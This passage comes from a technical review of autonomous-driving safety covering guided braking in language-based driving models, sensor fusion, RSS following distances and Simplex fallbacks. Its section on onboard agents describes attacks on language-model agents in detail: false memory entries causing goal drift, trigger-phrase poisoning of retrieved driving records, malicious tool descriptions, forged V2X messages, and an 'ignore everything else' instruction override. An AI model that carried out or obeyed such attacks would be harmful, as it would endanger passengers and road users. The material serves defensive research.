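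When the researchers supplied the exact position and size of each obstacle as guidance, intrusions fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining intrusions at these sites involved obstacles 8 m away. The decoder could therefore produce a safe stop, but without guidance the model had failed to link the obstacle to braking. Guidance also prevented all 13 collisions in the closed-loop test with the stopped car.

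A real vehicle doesn't have access to exact geometry, so the researchers estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's own image data. The table shows the share of paths that still entered the obstacle.

| Source of the stopping point | Original sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact geometry | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Summary statistics of the image data | 13.4% | 28.6% |
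| Image data with its spatial layout | 16.3% | 11.7% |

The summary statistics worked poorly at new sites because they discarded the layout of the image and overestimated short distances. Keeping the layout reduced the average distance error there from 3.3 m to 2.2 m. An error of 2.2 m moves the stopping point by the same amount, so the safety buffer has to cover it.

The automatic version didn't transfer to a simulator that generates images differently. Even after the researchers adapted it, it had trouble telling whether the car ahead was stopped or moving, which could make a vehicle brake for normal traffic. In the closed-loop test where guidance eliminated the collisions, it was always on and was given the exact geometry. It kept a median of 18 m between the two cars, which is safe but very cautious. A distorted estimate could also make guidance stop the car for an obstacle that doesn't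 exist.

The extra calculation took only 3.8 ms. Generating the six paths without guidance took 2.30 s in the researchers' set-up, compared with the 99 ms that NVIDIA reports for its road tests.

### Are speed errors more dangerous than image errors?

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by altering the speed and camera inputs of VAD, an end-to-end model that doesn't use language. The table shows the average path error and the share of plans that led to a collision.

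| Change to the input | Path error | Planned collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed raised by 50% | 3.20 m | 3.08% |

When VAD received blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its path error rose by only 9 cm. The test was open-loop, meaning VAD's planned path did not control the car, and the recorded car was usually driving straight along a clear road. A car that kept driving without cameras would eventually leave the road or hit something.

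In closed-loop tests, the direction of a speed error affects the driving score. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the test on VAD and on their own model, AdaptiveAD. The table gives the average driving scores on Bench2Drive (higher is better).

| Reported speed | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Halved | 41.2 | 45.8 |
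| Raised by 50% | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Always zero | 14.6 | 19.9 |

Halving the reported speed lowered VAD's score by 7%, while raising it by 50% lowered the score by 49%. In the open-loop version of the same test, the two changes led to similar path errors of 3.05 and 3.22 m. One likely reason for the difference is feedback. If a model tries to maintain a reported speed that is too high, the vehicle accelerates, and the reported speed rises again.

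AdaptiveAD reduces the problem by planning in two parallel branches and then combining them. One branch interprets the scene without speed data, and the other uses the ego vehicle's motion. Its score still fell by 40% when the reported speed was 50% too high. Leaving out explicit speed data doesn't guarantee safety either. In closed-loop tests by Cercola and colleagues, VaVAM, a model that plans from video alone, collided as often as Alpamayo 1.5 and left the drivable area in most runs.

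Large speed errors therefore seem to affect how far these models plan to travel more than image errors do, but the evidence doesn't show that speed errors are more dangerous overall. A 50% error is very large, and the studies didn't test the errors of a few per cent that a worn tyre might cause. If the effect on VAD shrank in proportion, a 2% error would shift the path by about 0.13 m. Images matter more for steering, and tests by Sahu and colleagues with blurred camera frames showed that they can matter a great deal in closed-loop driving.

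### Does the written reasoning help?

The most direct test of the trace's influence is to replace it and leave everything else unchanged. When Cercola and colleagues swapped traces between clips, the distance travelled changed less than when they removed any other input. An error in Alpamayo 1.5's trace therefore seems unlikely to cause a large braking error, but a correct trace can't be relied on to make the car brake either.

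In another test, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead, first facing along the lane and then turned across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average planned distance changed by only 0.41 m, and in the wrong direction. This test is less conclusive than the swap because turning the vehicle also changed the images, and many planned paths at that distance already included hard braking.

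A trace can still serve as a warning. In a separate set of scenes, a detector based on the model's image data identified 71% of the hazards, and the trace identified 55%. Raising an alarm when either one identified a hazard caught 87%, but increased the share of false alarms from 11% to 18%. With a better detector, adding the trace increased the share of hazards identified by only 0.9 percentage points and the share of false alarms by 16.7 points.

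The comparison behind NVIDIA's consistency reward could also run during a drive and raise an alarm if the trace calls for a stop but the path continues. This check would have caught many of the failures in which the vehicle stood across the lane. When the vehicle faced along the lane, about 90% of the traces didn't call for a stop, although some may have called for slowing down or following. The check would miss cases where the trace and the path are wrong in the same way.

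## Onboard agents with memory, goals and tools

An onboard agent here means a language model that keeps a memory, works towards a goal over several steps, and calls other software, known as tools, to look things up or carry out actions. The driving models described so far plan from recent inputs. An agent can also reuse information stored on earlier trips, so one false entry can affect a journey weeks after the original error.

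### Two agents and a fixed check

In Eslami and Yu's architecture, neither the Personal Agent nor the Driving Strategy Agent directly controls the steering or brakes. Each of their suggestions must pass the fixed safety check before it can influence the ordinary planner.

| Component | What it reads | What it stores | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent | The user's speech and other cues; map, traffic and charging services | Long-term preferences and habits | A description of the user's goal, without any manoeuvres |
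| Driving Strategy Agent | That goal, summaries of the scene, traffic rules, V2X messages | No long-term store specified | Suggested lane changes, spacing and routes |
| Safety check | The suggestion, and fixed limits on collision risk, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law | Nothing | Approval, a request for a revision, or a more cautious alternative |

The safety check contains no language model and keeps no record of earlier trips, so an attacker can't manipulate it through language or stored memories. Eslami and Yu designed this architecture to analyse risks and did not test it in a vehicle.

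### From a false memory to the wrong goal

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in general, describes memory as two operations:

new memory = U(old memory, record of the session)

retrieved context = ρ(memory, new request)

U is the agent's memory update after a session, and ρ is the search it runs before the next one. If the agent reads a false statement in a message, the statement becomes part of the session's record. U may then save it, and ρ may retrieve it long after the message has gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were easier to exploit if their design made them save and retrieve memories more readily, and that existing defences against malicious instructions did not cover this kind of attack.

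The in-car agents in *VehicleMemBench* (2026) store preferred settings, preferences that apply only in certain conditions, conflicts between users, and corrections. They look these up before operating the vehicle's systems. In *RESPOND* (2025), a research agent's memory affects the driving itself. If the user answers a proposal to keep to the lane with "accelerate", the agent links that action to the level of risk ahead and repeats it in later low-risk situations. One mistaken answer could therefore affect many later decisions.

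Eslami and Yu's first attack chain begins with a false preference in the Personal Agent's memory. The agent uses this preference to interpret later requests, and its estimate of what the user wants gradually becomes wrong, which is called goal drift. The Driving Strategy Agent then produces a good plan for the wrong goal, and the plan passes the safety check because it breaks no physical limit.

They illustrated the first steps with the language model Llama 3.1. They added a memory entry stating that the vehicle should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues, then gave the agents eight driving requests, some of them urgent. The proposed speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. Some were still above 45 km/h, so the model seems to have treated the entry as a reason for caution rather than a strict limit.

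This experiment measured speeds proposed in text, and no vehicle drove at them. Whether the lower speeds are physically safe, as Eslami and Yu describe them, depends on the road. If other traffic is moving at 90 km/h, a car travelling at 40 km/h is 50 km/h slower than the vehicles approaching from behind.

### Why a safe plan can serve the wrong goal

A physical safety check accepts a plan p in a scene s if the plan satisfies every limit:

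g₁(p, s) ≤ 0, g₂(p, s) ≤ 0, …, gₙ(p, s) ≤ 0

One of these conditions might require a minimum distance from other vehicles, and another might cap the acceleration. None of them includes the user's goal, so the car that drives smoothly to the wrong hospital passes. Stricter limits would make the drive gentler but would not correct the destination.

A false preference can also become harder to remove over time. Suppose a commuter can take a main road in 22 minutes or a back road in 25, and the agent scores each route in minutes and chooses the lower score. After mishearing a remark, the agent stores a preference for avoiding the main road and adds 5 minutes to that road's score, so it now chooses the back road. It also treats each uncorrected trip as evidence that the commuter likes the back road, and adds another 0.1 minutes to the main road's score each time.

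| Trips on the back road | Main road's score | Score if the user deletes the false entry | Route after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 22 | Main road |
| 20 | 29 | 24 | Main road |
| 40 | 31 | 26 | Back road |

After more than 30 trips, deleting the original entry no longer restores the faster route, because the agent has learned from its own mistake to prefer the slower one. By the fortieth trip, the commuter has lost two hours, although each journey was legal, smooth and only three minutes longer than necessary. A check that keeps no record of earlier trips can't detect this pattern.

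### A false message that outlasts its sender

Another of Eslami and Yu's chains starts in communication, when an attacker poses as a trusted source and sends a false traffic update or roadworks warning. The Driving Strategy Agent accepts the message as a constraint and plans a detour or a lower speed. Nothing in either plan would make the safety check reject it.

One test used a false roadside message stating that maintenance work had reduced the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. In one highway case, the proposed speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h. In a residential case with a different message about "community initiatives", it fell from 45 to 9 km/h. The test covered four scenarios and again measured only proposed speeds. Slowing down would have been correct if the roadworks message had been genuine, so the failure in that case was mainly in trusting the sender.

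False V2X messages can also mislead a vehicle without agents, but an agent may save the information. If the messages make the car drive slowly and the Personal Agent records this as a preference, the car may keep driving slowly after the messages stop. Eslami and Yu raise this possibility but do not test it.

### What the severity scores mean

Eslami and Yu took fifteen threats from a list by the software-security organisation OWASP and rated each one from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it lasts, and how far it distorts the user's goals. They then added the four ratings and classed a threat as critical if it scored at least 14 out of 16.

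They repeated the scoring for manually driven and autonomous vehicles, with agents of low, medium and high capability. The table gives some of the totals.

| Threat | Manual, low | Manual, high | Autonomous, low | Autonomous, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | 4 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Misread goal | 6 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| False messages between agents | 6 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
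| Too many questions for the user | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

These scores are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. None of the four ratings covers how likely an attack is, so a threat that scores 15 isn't necessarily more common than one that scores 7. Adding the ratings also treats them as interchangeable. A threat rated critical for safety and low on the other three scores 7, the same as one rated low for safety and moderate on the other three.

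The paper's scoring also has some inconsistencies. It gives a total of 7 for false memory in an autonomous vehicle with low-capability agents, but the ratings add up to 6, as in the table. For malicious code in a manual vehicle with high-capability agents, it gives 13, but the ratings add up to 14. The correct total would move the threat from high to critical. Eslami and Yu also write that autonomy makes every threat worse, but their scores for overloading the user with questions fall slightly with autonomy when agents have medium or high capability.

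*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) is more cautious about similar risks. It presents the higher-level threats to agents as hypotheses, and its experiments tested only image classifiers.

### Poisoned memories of past drives

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on a driving agent's memory, an attack on Agent-Driver. This research system searches about 23,000 records of past driving for situations like the present one and gives the closest matches to a language model as examples of what to do.

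The researchers added 20 records, less than 0.1% of the total. They took each one from a scene in which the vehicle had stopped and changed only the text, adding a short trigger phrase. When a later request contained the same phrase, the search tended to return the added records, and the model tended to copy their action. All 20 records could have passed a check of whether the stored action suited the scene.

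With GPT-3.5 as the language model and one of two search methods, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 80% of cases. When that happened, it chose a sudden stop 68.5% of the time. The planned path deviated by more than a set limit over the next three seconds in 56.8% of cases. Without the phrase, the agent chose the correct action 91.1% of the time, compared with 91.6% before the attack, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem.

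Chen and colleagues call the 56.8% an end-to-end success rate, but it describes planned paths, not closed-loop driving. Some of those deviations may have had causes other than the attack. A weaker attack filled the search results with poisoned records in only 18.5% of cases, yet the path deviated in 37.8%. Chen and colleagues give no deviation rate for the agent without an attack. When a version of Llama 3 replaced GPT-3.5, the agent chose to stop much more often (94.7%), but its path deviated slightly less often (54.7%). As with Alpamayo, a changed decision in the text did not always change the path.

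The attacker needs to write to the agent's memory and later get the trigger phrase into a request. The second step may be hard in a car whose software generates the requests from sensor data. Rephrasing each request before the search lowered the path result only from 56.8% to 50%.

### Corrupted tools and errors passed between agents

An agent usually chooses a tool by reading a short description of what it does. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) studies an attacker who can alter these descriptions and add a malicious tool, for example by compromising a software supplier. In Agent-Driver, one agent calls the perception tools and passes the results to others that handle memory, reasoning and planning. If the first agent calls a malicious tool that falsely reports a clear road, the others can reason correctly and still produce a dangerous plan.

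The agent called a tool 18.3% of the time when the tool's description was normal and 34.5% of the time when it was misleading. The rate rose to 98% when the description imitated the format of a tool call, probably because language models tend to copy the patterns they are shown.

Long and Li measured the paths that two systems, Agent-Driver and a modified version of AgentThink, planned on recorded nuScenes drives. The last column gives the share of plans that strayed more than 3 m from the human driver's path or led to a collision.

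| System | Average path error | Planned collisions | Over 3 m or collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver, no attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% |
| Agent-Driver, false tool | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% |
| AgentThink, no attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% |
| AgentThink, false tool | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% |

Most of the successful attacks were therefore large deviations without a planned collision. A physical check wouldn't necessarily reject them. If a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason, after three seconds it is 26 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, without exceeding normal braking limits.

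The attack's success rate also depended on the route the false result took through the system. When the result went straight to the planning agent, the rate fell sharply once the researchers counted only deviations of more than 10 m as successes. When it went through the memory or reasoning agents first, the rate stayed at about 30–40% even with a 20 m threshold. Long and Li suggest that these agents reinterpreted and reinforced the error, but they did not test this explanation separately.

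Long and Li also tried eight defences that reworded prompts, labelled tool outputs or added safety instructions and memories. The best reduced the attack's success rate from 86.3% to 78.7%. These defences are mostly designed to catch suspicious instructions, whereas the false tool returned plausible data through a channel the agents trusted. Long and Li recommend checking where a tool comes from and what it does before an agent can call it.

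### Closed-loop tests of messages and instructions

In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how false messages affect closed-loop driving. They ran 32 difficult scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Four vehicles, each driven by a language-model agent, described the scene and their intentions to one another in words.

| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions (lower is better) |
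|---|---|---|---|
| True messages | 55.9 | 72% | 0.51 |
| No messages shared | 34.7 | 56% | 1.04 |
| Some messages lost | 39.6 | 58% | 1.49 |
| False messages | 30.3 | 43% | 0.55 |
| False messages, with checks | 51.3 | 63% | 0.49 |

The vehicles scored lower with false messages than with no messages. False messages mainly reduced how much of the route the vehicles completed, and hardly increased vehicle collisions. Lost messages led to far more collisions. The driving score alone would not show whether a vehicle failed to arrive or crashed.

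The checks compared each message with the receiving vehicle's own view and with other messages, and recovered most of the lost score. But the simulator paused until every model had answered, so the results don't include the effect of waiting for answers on a real road.

Instructions from the user can be unsafe too. In a modular system, a rule-based planner can delay a requested lane change until there is room, while a VLA has to learn when to do so. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on 150 closed-loop simulated routes, giving them instructions that were dangerous at that moment, for example because a hazard had just appeared. The best version of SimLingo, an existing model, had 60 collisions, compared with 38 for their own model. Before planning a path, their model decides whether to follow the instruction, follow it cautiously or override it.

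A model that ignores every instruction could look safe in this test. SimLingo carried out 83% of lane-change instructions in an open-loop test but none in closed-loop driving. Xie and colleagues therefore also tested safe instructions on empty roads. *Language2Drive* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison that runs the same scene twice with different requests, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that turns left regardless of the request would fail the second run.

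Results for malicious text also vary by model. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that a command to ignore everything else and reply with a nonsense word could override a driving model's images and reasoning, whereas Alpamayo often ignored clearly worded malicious instructions in *ReasonBreak*. Software can easily detect a nonsense reply because it contains no path, but a plausible path to the wrong place is much harder to detect.

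### Limiting what agents can change

Separating the agents' authority limits how much damage one of them can do. A corrupted Personal Agent can change the destination but can't order the car to swerve. This separation doesn't prevent goal drift, because every agent in that chain stays within its authority. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the agents may be less clearly separated in a real car if they share memory or computing resources. They suggest reducing the agents' capabilities when the system is under threat, but warn that an attacker could trigger this to make the vehicle perform worse.

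Recording the source of each memory would help identify entries that their source couldn't support. For example, a claim that the car has an internal fault should come from its diagnostic system, not from a conversation or a web page. *CyberLLM* (2026), a proposal for agents that defend vehicles against cyberattacks, uses signed memory and an independent guard that checks each action. But as with V2X messages, a valid signature doesn't prove that an entry is true, and the misheard remark in the commuter example would have one.

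Expiry dates remove old entries, including ones that were once correct. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that stored preferences can become misleading when habits change or a software update alters what the vehicle can do. But expiry also has to cover anything the agent has learned from an entry. With two trips per working day, a 30-day limit would delete the commuter's false preference after about 43 trips, but by then the learned preference would already be strong enough to keep the car on the back road.

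Logging makes it possible to trace and undo that kind of error. If the log links each learned preference to the entry behind it, the software can delete both. The software can also add up small delays over many trips. In the commuter example, an alert for any detour longer than five minutes would never activate, but an alert for a total of one hour would activate after 20 trips, when deleting the entry could still restore the main road. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* recommends keeping traceable records of memory changes and software versions, and comparing long-term memory with recent history alone and with no memory. If the simpler versions work as well, storing the extra information is unnecessary.

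Asking the user to confirm a goal is the most direct way to check it, because the user knows where they want to go. Users would soon answer carelessly if the car asked about every decision, so it should probably ask only about a new destination or a lasting change in preferences. Memory can also weaken this check. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) tests whether an agent should act, ask or refuse, and a stored preference can change the right answer from asking to acting. If memory falsely records that the user has already approved an action, the car could therefore skip the question that would have exposed the error. It would be safer to let memory add confirmations but not remove them for actions that affect where or how the car drives.

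### Agents in cars on sale

Xie and colleagues report that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has released a vision-language-action model (VLA) in customers' cars, and that NVIDIA is bringing Alpamayo to production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. These language-based driving models can directly influence the car's path, but a VLA is not necessarily an agent with long-term memory and tools.

None of the experiments above attacked a production car or showed that a car on sale lets an agent's long-term memory choose its manoeuvres. It is better established that agents can influence navigation, since voice assistants in many cars can set a destination. An assistant that sets the wrong one can misdirect a car whose driving software is working correctly, although a human driver may notice and correct the error. In a driverless car, the passenger would have to recognise the wrong route and have a way to change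 it.

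## Cross-checks, safety limits and fallback manoeuvres

A false preference can send a vehicle to the wrong place without breaking any physical limit. Errors in distance, speed and position are easier to catch because the vehicle has several chances to catch them before it acts. It can compare one sensor with another, leave more room when an estimate is doubtful, block an action that breaks a fixed limit and, if those measures fail, stop.

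### When fusion outvotes a bad sensor

Random pulse timing and similar defences protect a single sensor. Fusion is meant to protect the vehicle when one sensor fails anyway, but its success depends on how the software combines the readings. One common method weights each reading z by the inverse of its variance σ²:

fused distance = Σ(z/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²)

Suppose a car is 40 m ahead and three sensors measure the distance to it. The last column shows how much the fused distance changes if only that sensor reads 5 m too high.

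| Sensor | Typical error | Share of the weight | Shift in fused distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.1 m | 89.8% | 4.49 m |
| Radar | 0.3 m | 10.0% | 0.50 m |
| Camera | 2 m | 0.2% | 0.01 m |

Fusion by weighted average removes almost all of the camera's error but only a tenth of the lidar's. Each sensor is weighted by its usual precision, so the most precise one dominates even when it is faulty. Taking the middle reading would work better here. If the lidar reads 45 m, the radar 40.1 m and the camera 39 m, the middle reading is 40.1 m. However, this method requires at least two sensors without faults, and it is less accurate than the weighted average in normal driving.

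The software also has to decide whether an object exists. If a report from any one of three sensors is enough, an attacker can create a false car by fooling one sensor but must fool all three to hide a real one. Requiring all three to agree makes a false car harder to create but a real one easier to hide. Requiring two out of three to agree is a compromise between the risks of false braking and missed obstacles.

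In their survey, Zhang and colleagues say that an attack's error reaches the planner only if it dominates the result of sensor fusion. Many recent detectors fuse camera and lidar data inside one neural network, where no engineer sets the weights, so it can be hard to predict which sensor will dominate. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng and colleagues altered the camera images given to camera-lidar networks but left the lidar data intact, and the detection score of a target object fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

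### Attacks that two sensors agree on

Hallyburton and colleagues tested lidar spoofing against fusion in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Earlier spoofing attacks, which placed a false car in an empty space, failed because the camera showed nothing there. The researchers then placed the false lidar points in line with a real car, but nearer or further away. The camera showed a car in that direction but measured its distance poorly, so the two sensors' data appeared consistent. All eight perception systems they tested, some with fusion and some with lidar alone, were vulnerable.

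An attacker can also use one physical object to mislead both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shape of objects such as a traffic cone so that neither the camera nor the lidar detector recognised them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fusion software in open-source driving systems. In simulation, a vehicle using one of those systems hit the object in every run. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but they tested collisions only in simulation. Both studies concerned fusion of cameras and lidar, so a radar might have supplied the missing evidence.

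### Why redundancy fails when errors share a cause

Suppose each of three sensors misses an object 1% of the time, and the software registers the object only if at least two sensors detect it. If the misses are independent, the software misses the object about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If half of each sensor's misses instead come from a single cause that affects all three, such as thick spray from a lorry, the software misses the object about 0.51% of the time. This is about 17 times as often, even though each sensor still misses the object 1% of the time.

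Weather is only one such cause. An error in the clock, the vehicle's estimated position or the calibration that aligns the sensors can shift the data from every sensor. Two detectors trained on similar data may both fail on an unusual object. Adding a fourth sensor helps little in these cases if it relies on the same clock, position estimate or training data.

Fusion also can't correct an error that arises after it, such as the discarded tracking history in the Tempe crash.

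### Planning around uncertain forecasts

A planner can keep further away from objects whose position or movement is uncertain. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested such a planner on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark for planning software.

Their planner takes in a route, the ego vehicle's state and several possible futures for each nearby vehicle. Each future gives an expected position μ at every step and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the error may be in each direction. The planner draws an ellipse around the expected position that should contain the other vehicle's centre y with probability p:

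(y − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(y − μ) ≤ β

The planner then widens the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the ego vehicle's centre outside the result. The value of β depends on p and is 5.99 for p = 0.95. If the typical sideways error is 0.3 m, the planner therefore leaves an extra 0.3 × √5.99 = 0.73 m to the side.

If the forecast's uncertainty estimates are accurate, the chance of avoiding a collision with any one vehicle at any one step is at least p. With p = 0.95, this still allows a risk of up to 50% of colliding with a given vehicle over a ten-step plan, although the real risk should be much lower because most positions inside the forbidden area don't lead to a collision. The planner also treats vehicles as rectangles that don't rotate.

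The most important assumption is that the forecast states its uncertainty correctly. If the typical error is 0.6 m in each direction but the forecast gives 0.3 m, an ellipse designed to contain the other vehicle 95% of the time contains it only 53% of the time. A distortion that makes a forecast wrong without increasing its stated uncertainty therefore removes much of the protection.

### What the nuPlan study found

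Shah and colleagues compared three forecasting methods. Trajectron++ receives one label for each object. HAICU has the same basic design but also receives the probability of each class, such as 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian. The third method assumes that every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. Giving a forecasting model the class probabilities could reduce the harm from switching labels like those that preceded the Tempe crash.

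The table gives the results for plans covering the next 3 or 8 seconds. A higher closed-loop score is better. Time to collision is how long the ego vehicle would take to hit something if everyone kept moving at constant velocity.

| Forecasting method | Error of 8 s forecast | Score, 3 s plans | Score, 8 s plans | Time to collision, 8 s plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.19 s |
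| HAICU | 5.70 m | 0.72 | 0.79 | 2.52 s |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.69 s |

HAICU had the largest forecast error but the best driving scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for a planner of this kind, a realistic spread of possible positions matters more than an accurate central guess. On their main measure of that spread, HAICU scored better than Trajectron++. However, the constant-velocity method scored far worse than both, yet still led to better driving than Trajectron++, so the quality of the spread can't fully explain the driving scores. HAICU's 0.07 lead over constant velocity in the 8-second test could also be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of 0.04.

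The study also doesn't show directly that class probabilities made the driving safer. The researchers trained both models on PUP, a dataset that records those probabilities, but the driving test used nuPlan, which does not contain them. HAICU therefore drove without the information that was supposed to give it an advantage. The closed-loop test compares two trained models whose forecasts differ, partly because of how they were trained.

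In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues multiplied every covariance matrix by a factor α before passing it to the planner, which changes the width of the ellipse by √α. With HAICU, cutting the covariance to a quarter raised the ego vehicle's progress from 0.60 to 0.70 of the human driver's but reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 s. Multiplying the covariance by five lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64 without increasing the time to collision. With Trajectron++, the results showed no clear pattern, and no scaling raised the score above 0.58. Making a planner more cautious everywhere is therefore a poor substitute for forecasts that indicate where caution is needed.

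### Correcting perception while the vehicle drives

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a worst case instead of probabilities. Their method first learns which true situations could have produced a given perception output. During the drive, it finds the riskiest of these and gives it to the controller in place of the original estimate.

For example, suppose the camera software reports a car 30 m ahead in fog. If past data shows that the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33 m, the controller acts as if the car were 24 m away. In the paper's notation, M⁻¹(y) is the set of states x that could lie behind an output y, R is the set of states from which the vehicle can stay safe, and J measures risk:

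chosen state = the x in M⁻¹(y) ∩ R with the largest J(x)

The inputs are the estimated distance to the car ahead, the distance from the lane centre and the angle to the lane. To learn M⁻¹, the researchers drove for three hours in the CARLA simulator under 20 weather settings and on three road shapes. They collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs and trained a Bayesian neural network on them, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one.

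Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected vehicle always stays within R if three conditions hold:

- the set M⁻¹(y) always contains the true state
- the controller would be safe with perfect perception
- any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one

Braking naturally meets the last condition, since a vehicle that brakes in time for a car 24 m away will also stop for one 33 m away. The condition is harder to meet for steering. If the vehicle might be 0.8 m left of the lane centre or 0.5 m right of it, the left position is riskier, but steering right to correct for it would make things worse if the vehicle were really on the right. The researchers adjusted their risk measure by trial and error to satisfy the condition.

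The tests covered 54 combinations of three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With the real perception software, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, while the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the method did not succeed merely by driving very slowly.

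Miao and colleagues found that the true state was outside the learned set in all 12 remaining failures. On data held back from training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof's first condition failed for about one output in eleven. The same correction rescued all 15 unsafe runs with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. This may be because some controllers steer the vehicle into states that were rare in the training data.

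The five bad-weather settings were deliberately severe, so the failure rate of 45 out of 54 can't be applied to ordinary driving. The training data contained fog and rain but no attacks. If an attacker caused an output that fog never produces, the learned set could miss the true state, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### A fixed limit on following distance

The controllers in that test relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to decide when to brake for an imminent collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed RSS in 2017 as a set of mathematical rules for safe driving. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a car ahead:

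d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r is the ego vehicle's speed, v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the ego vehicle's response time. The rule assumes a worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at up to b_max, while the ego vehicle accelerates at up to a until it responds and then brakes at no less than b_min. If the formula gives a negative value, the required distance is zero.

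Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The ego vehicle covers 7.75 m before it responds and 21.33 m while braking, and the car ahead needs 14.06 m to stop:

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 14.06 = 15.0 m

If the measurements are right and both vehicles stay within the assumed limits, the ego vehicle can't run into the car ahead. The formula doesn't allow for measurement errors, so each one reduces the real margin.

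| Error in measurement | Distance the rule requires | Missing distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 m | 0 m |
| Gap measured 1 m too long | 15.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Car ahead measured 1 m/s too fast | 13.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Ego vehicle measured 1 m/s too slow | 11.9 m | 3.1 m |
| Both vehicles measured 1 m/s too slow | 13.8 m | 1.3 m |

An error in the ego vehicle's speed has the largest effect because the formula squares that speed and divides it by the weaker braking rate. If the ego vehicle followed at a distance of 11.9 m and the worst case occurred, it would hit the stopped car ahead at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

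In the last row, the radar correctly measures the difference in speed between the vehicle and the car ahead, but the vehicle's own speed reading is too low. The software adds the two to find the speed of the car ahead, so both speeds are too low and their effects on the required distance partly cancel. The effect of a speed error also grows with speed. At 30 m/s, overestimating the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s shortens the required distance by 3.8 m, twice as much as at 15 m/s.

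An engineer can add the largest expected errors to the formula. Covering an error of 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the ego vehicle's speed would increase the required gap from 15 m to about 19 m. Larger gaps encourage other drivers to cut in, which immediately uses up the margin. No allowance helps if the detector misses the car ahead completely, because the software then has no distance to check.

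### Handing control to a simpler system

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex design, which applies limits by switching controllers. A complex controller does the normal driving, and engineers don't have to prove that it is safe. A simpler controller runs alongside it, and engineers can verify how this one behaves. It might, for example, keep the vehicle in its lane and brake. A decision module switches to the simpler controller before the vehicle reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

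Timing the switch to the backup is difficult. At 15 m/s, a backup that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s must take over at least 26.25 m before a stationary obstacle. If the module checks every 0.1 s, the vehicle may travel another 1.5 m before the next check, so the module has to switch at 27.75 m or earlier. The module can't rely on the complex controller to steer around the obstacle, even though that controller may have a good plan for doing so.

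Simplex protects against mistakes by the complex controller, including a learned driver, but not against a wrong estimate shared by both controllers and the decision module. If all three use a lidar detector that has missed a stopped car, the module won't switch controllers to avoid it. A separate obstacle detector, preferably with a different sensor, makes the check more independent. Combining Simplex with a method like that of Miao and colleagues would let the module check the riskiest plausible state instead of the most likely one.

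A module that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the backup takes over needlessly about once every three hours. If the vehicle needs the backup once in 1,000 hours, there will be 360 false takeovers for every useful one.

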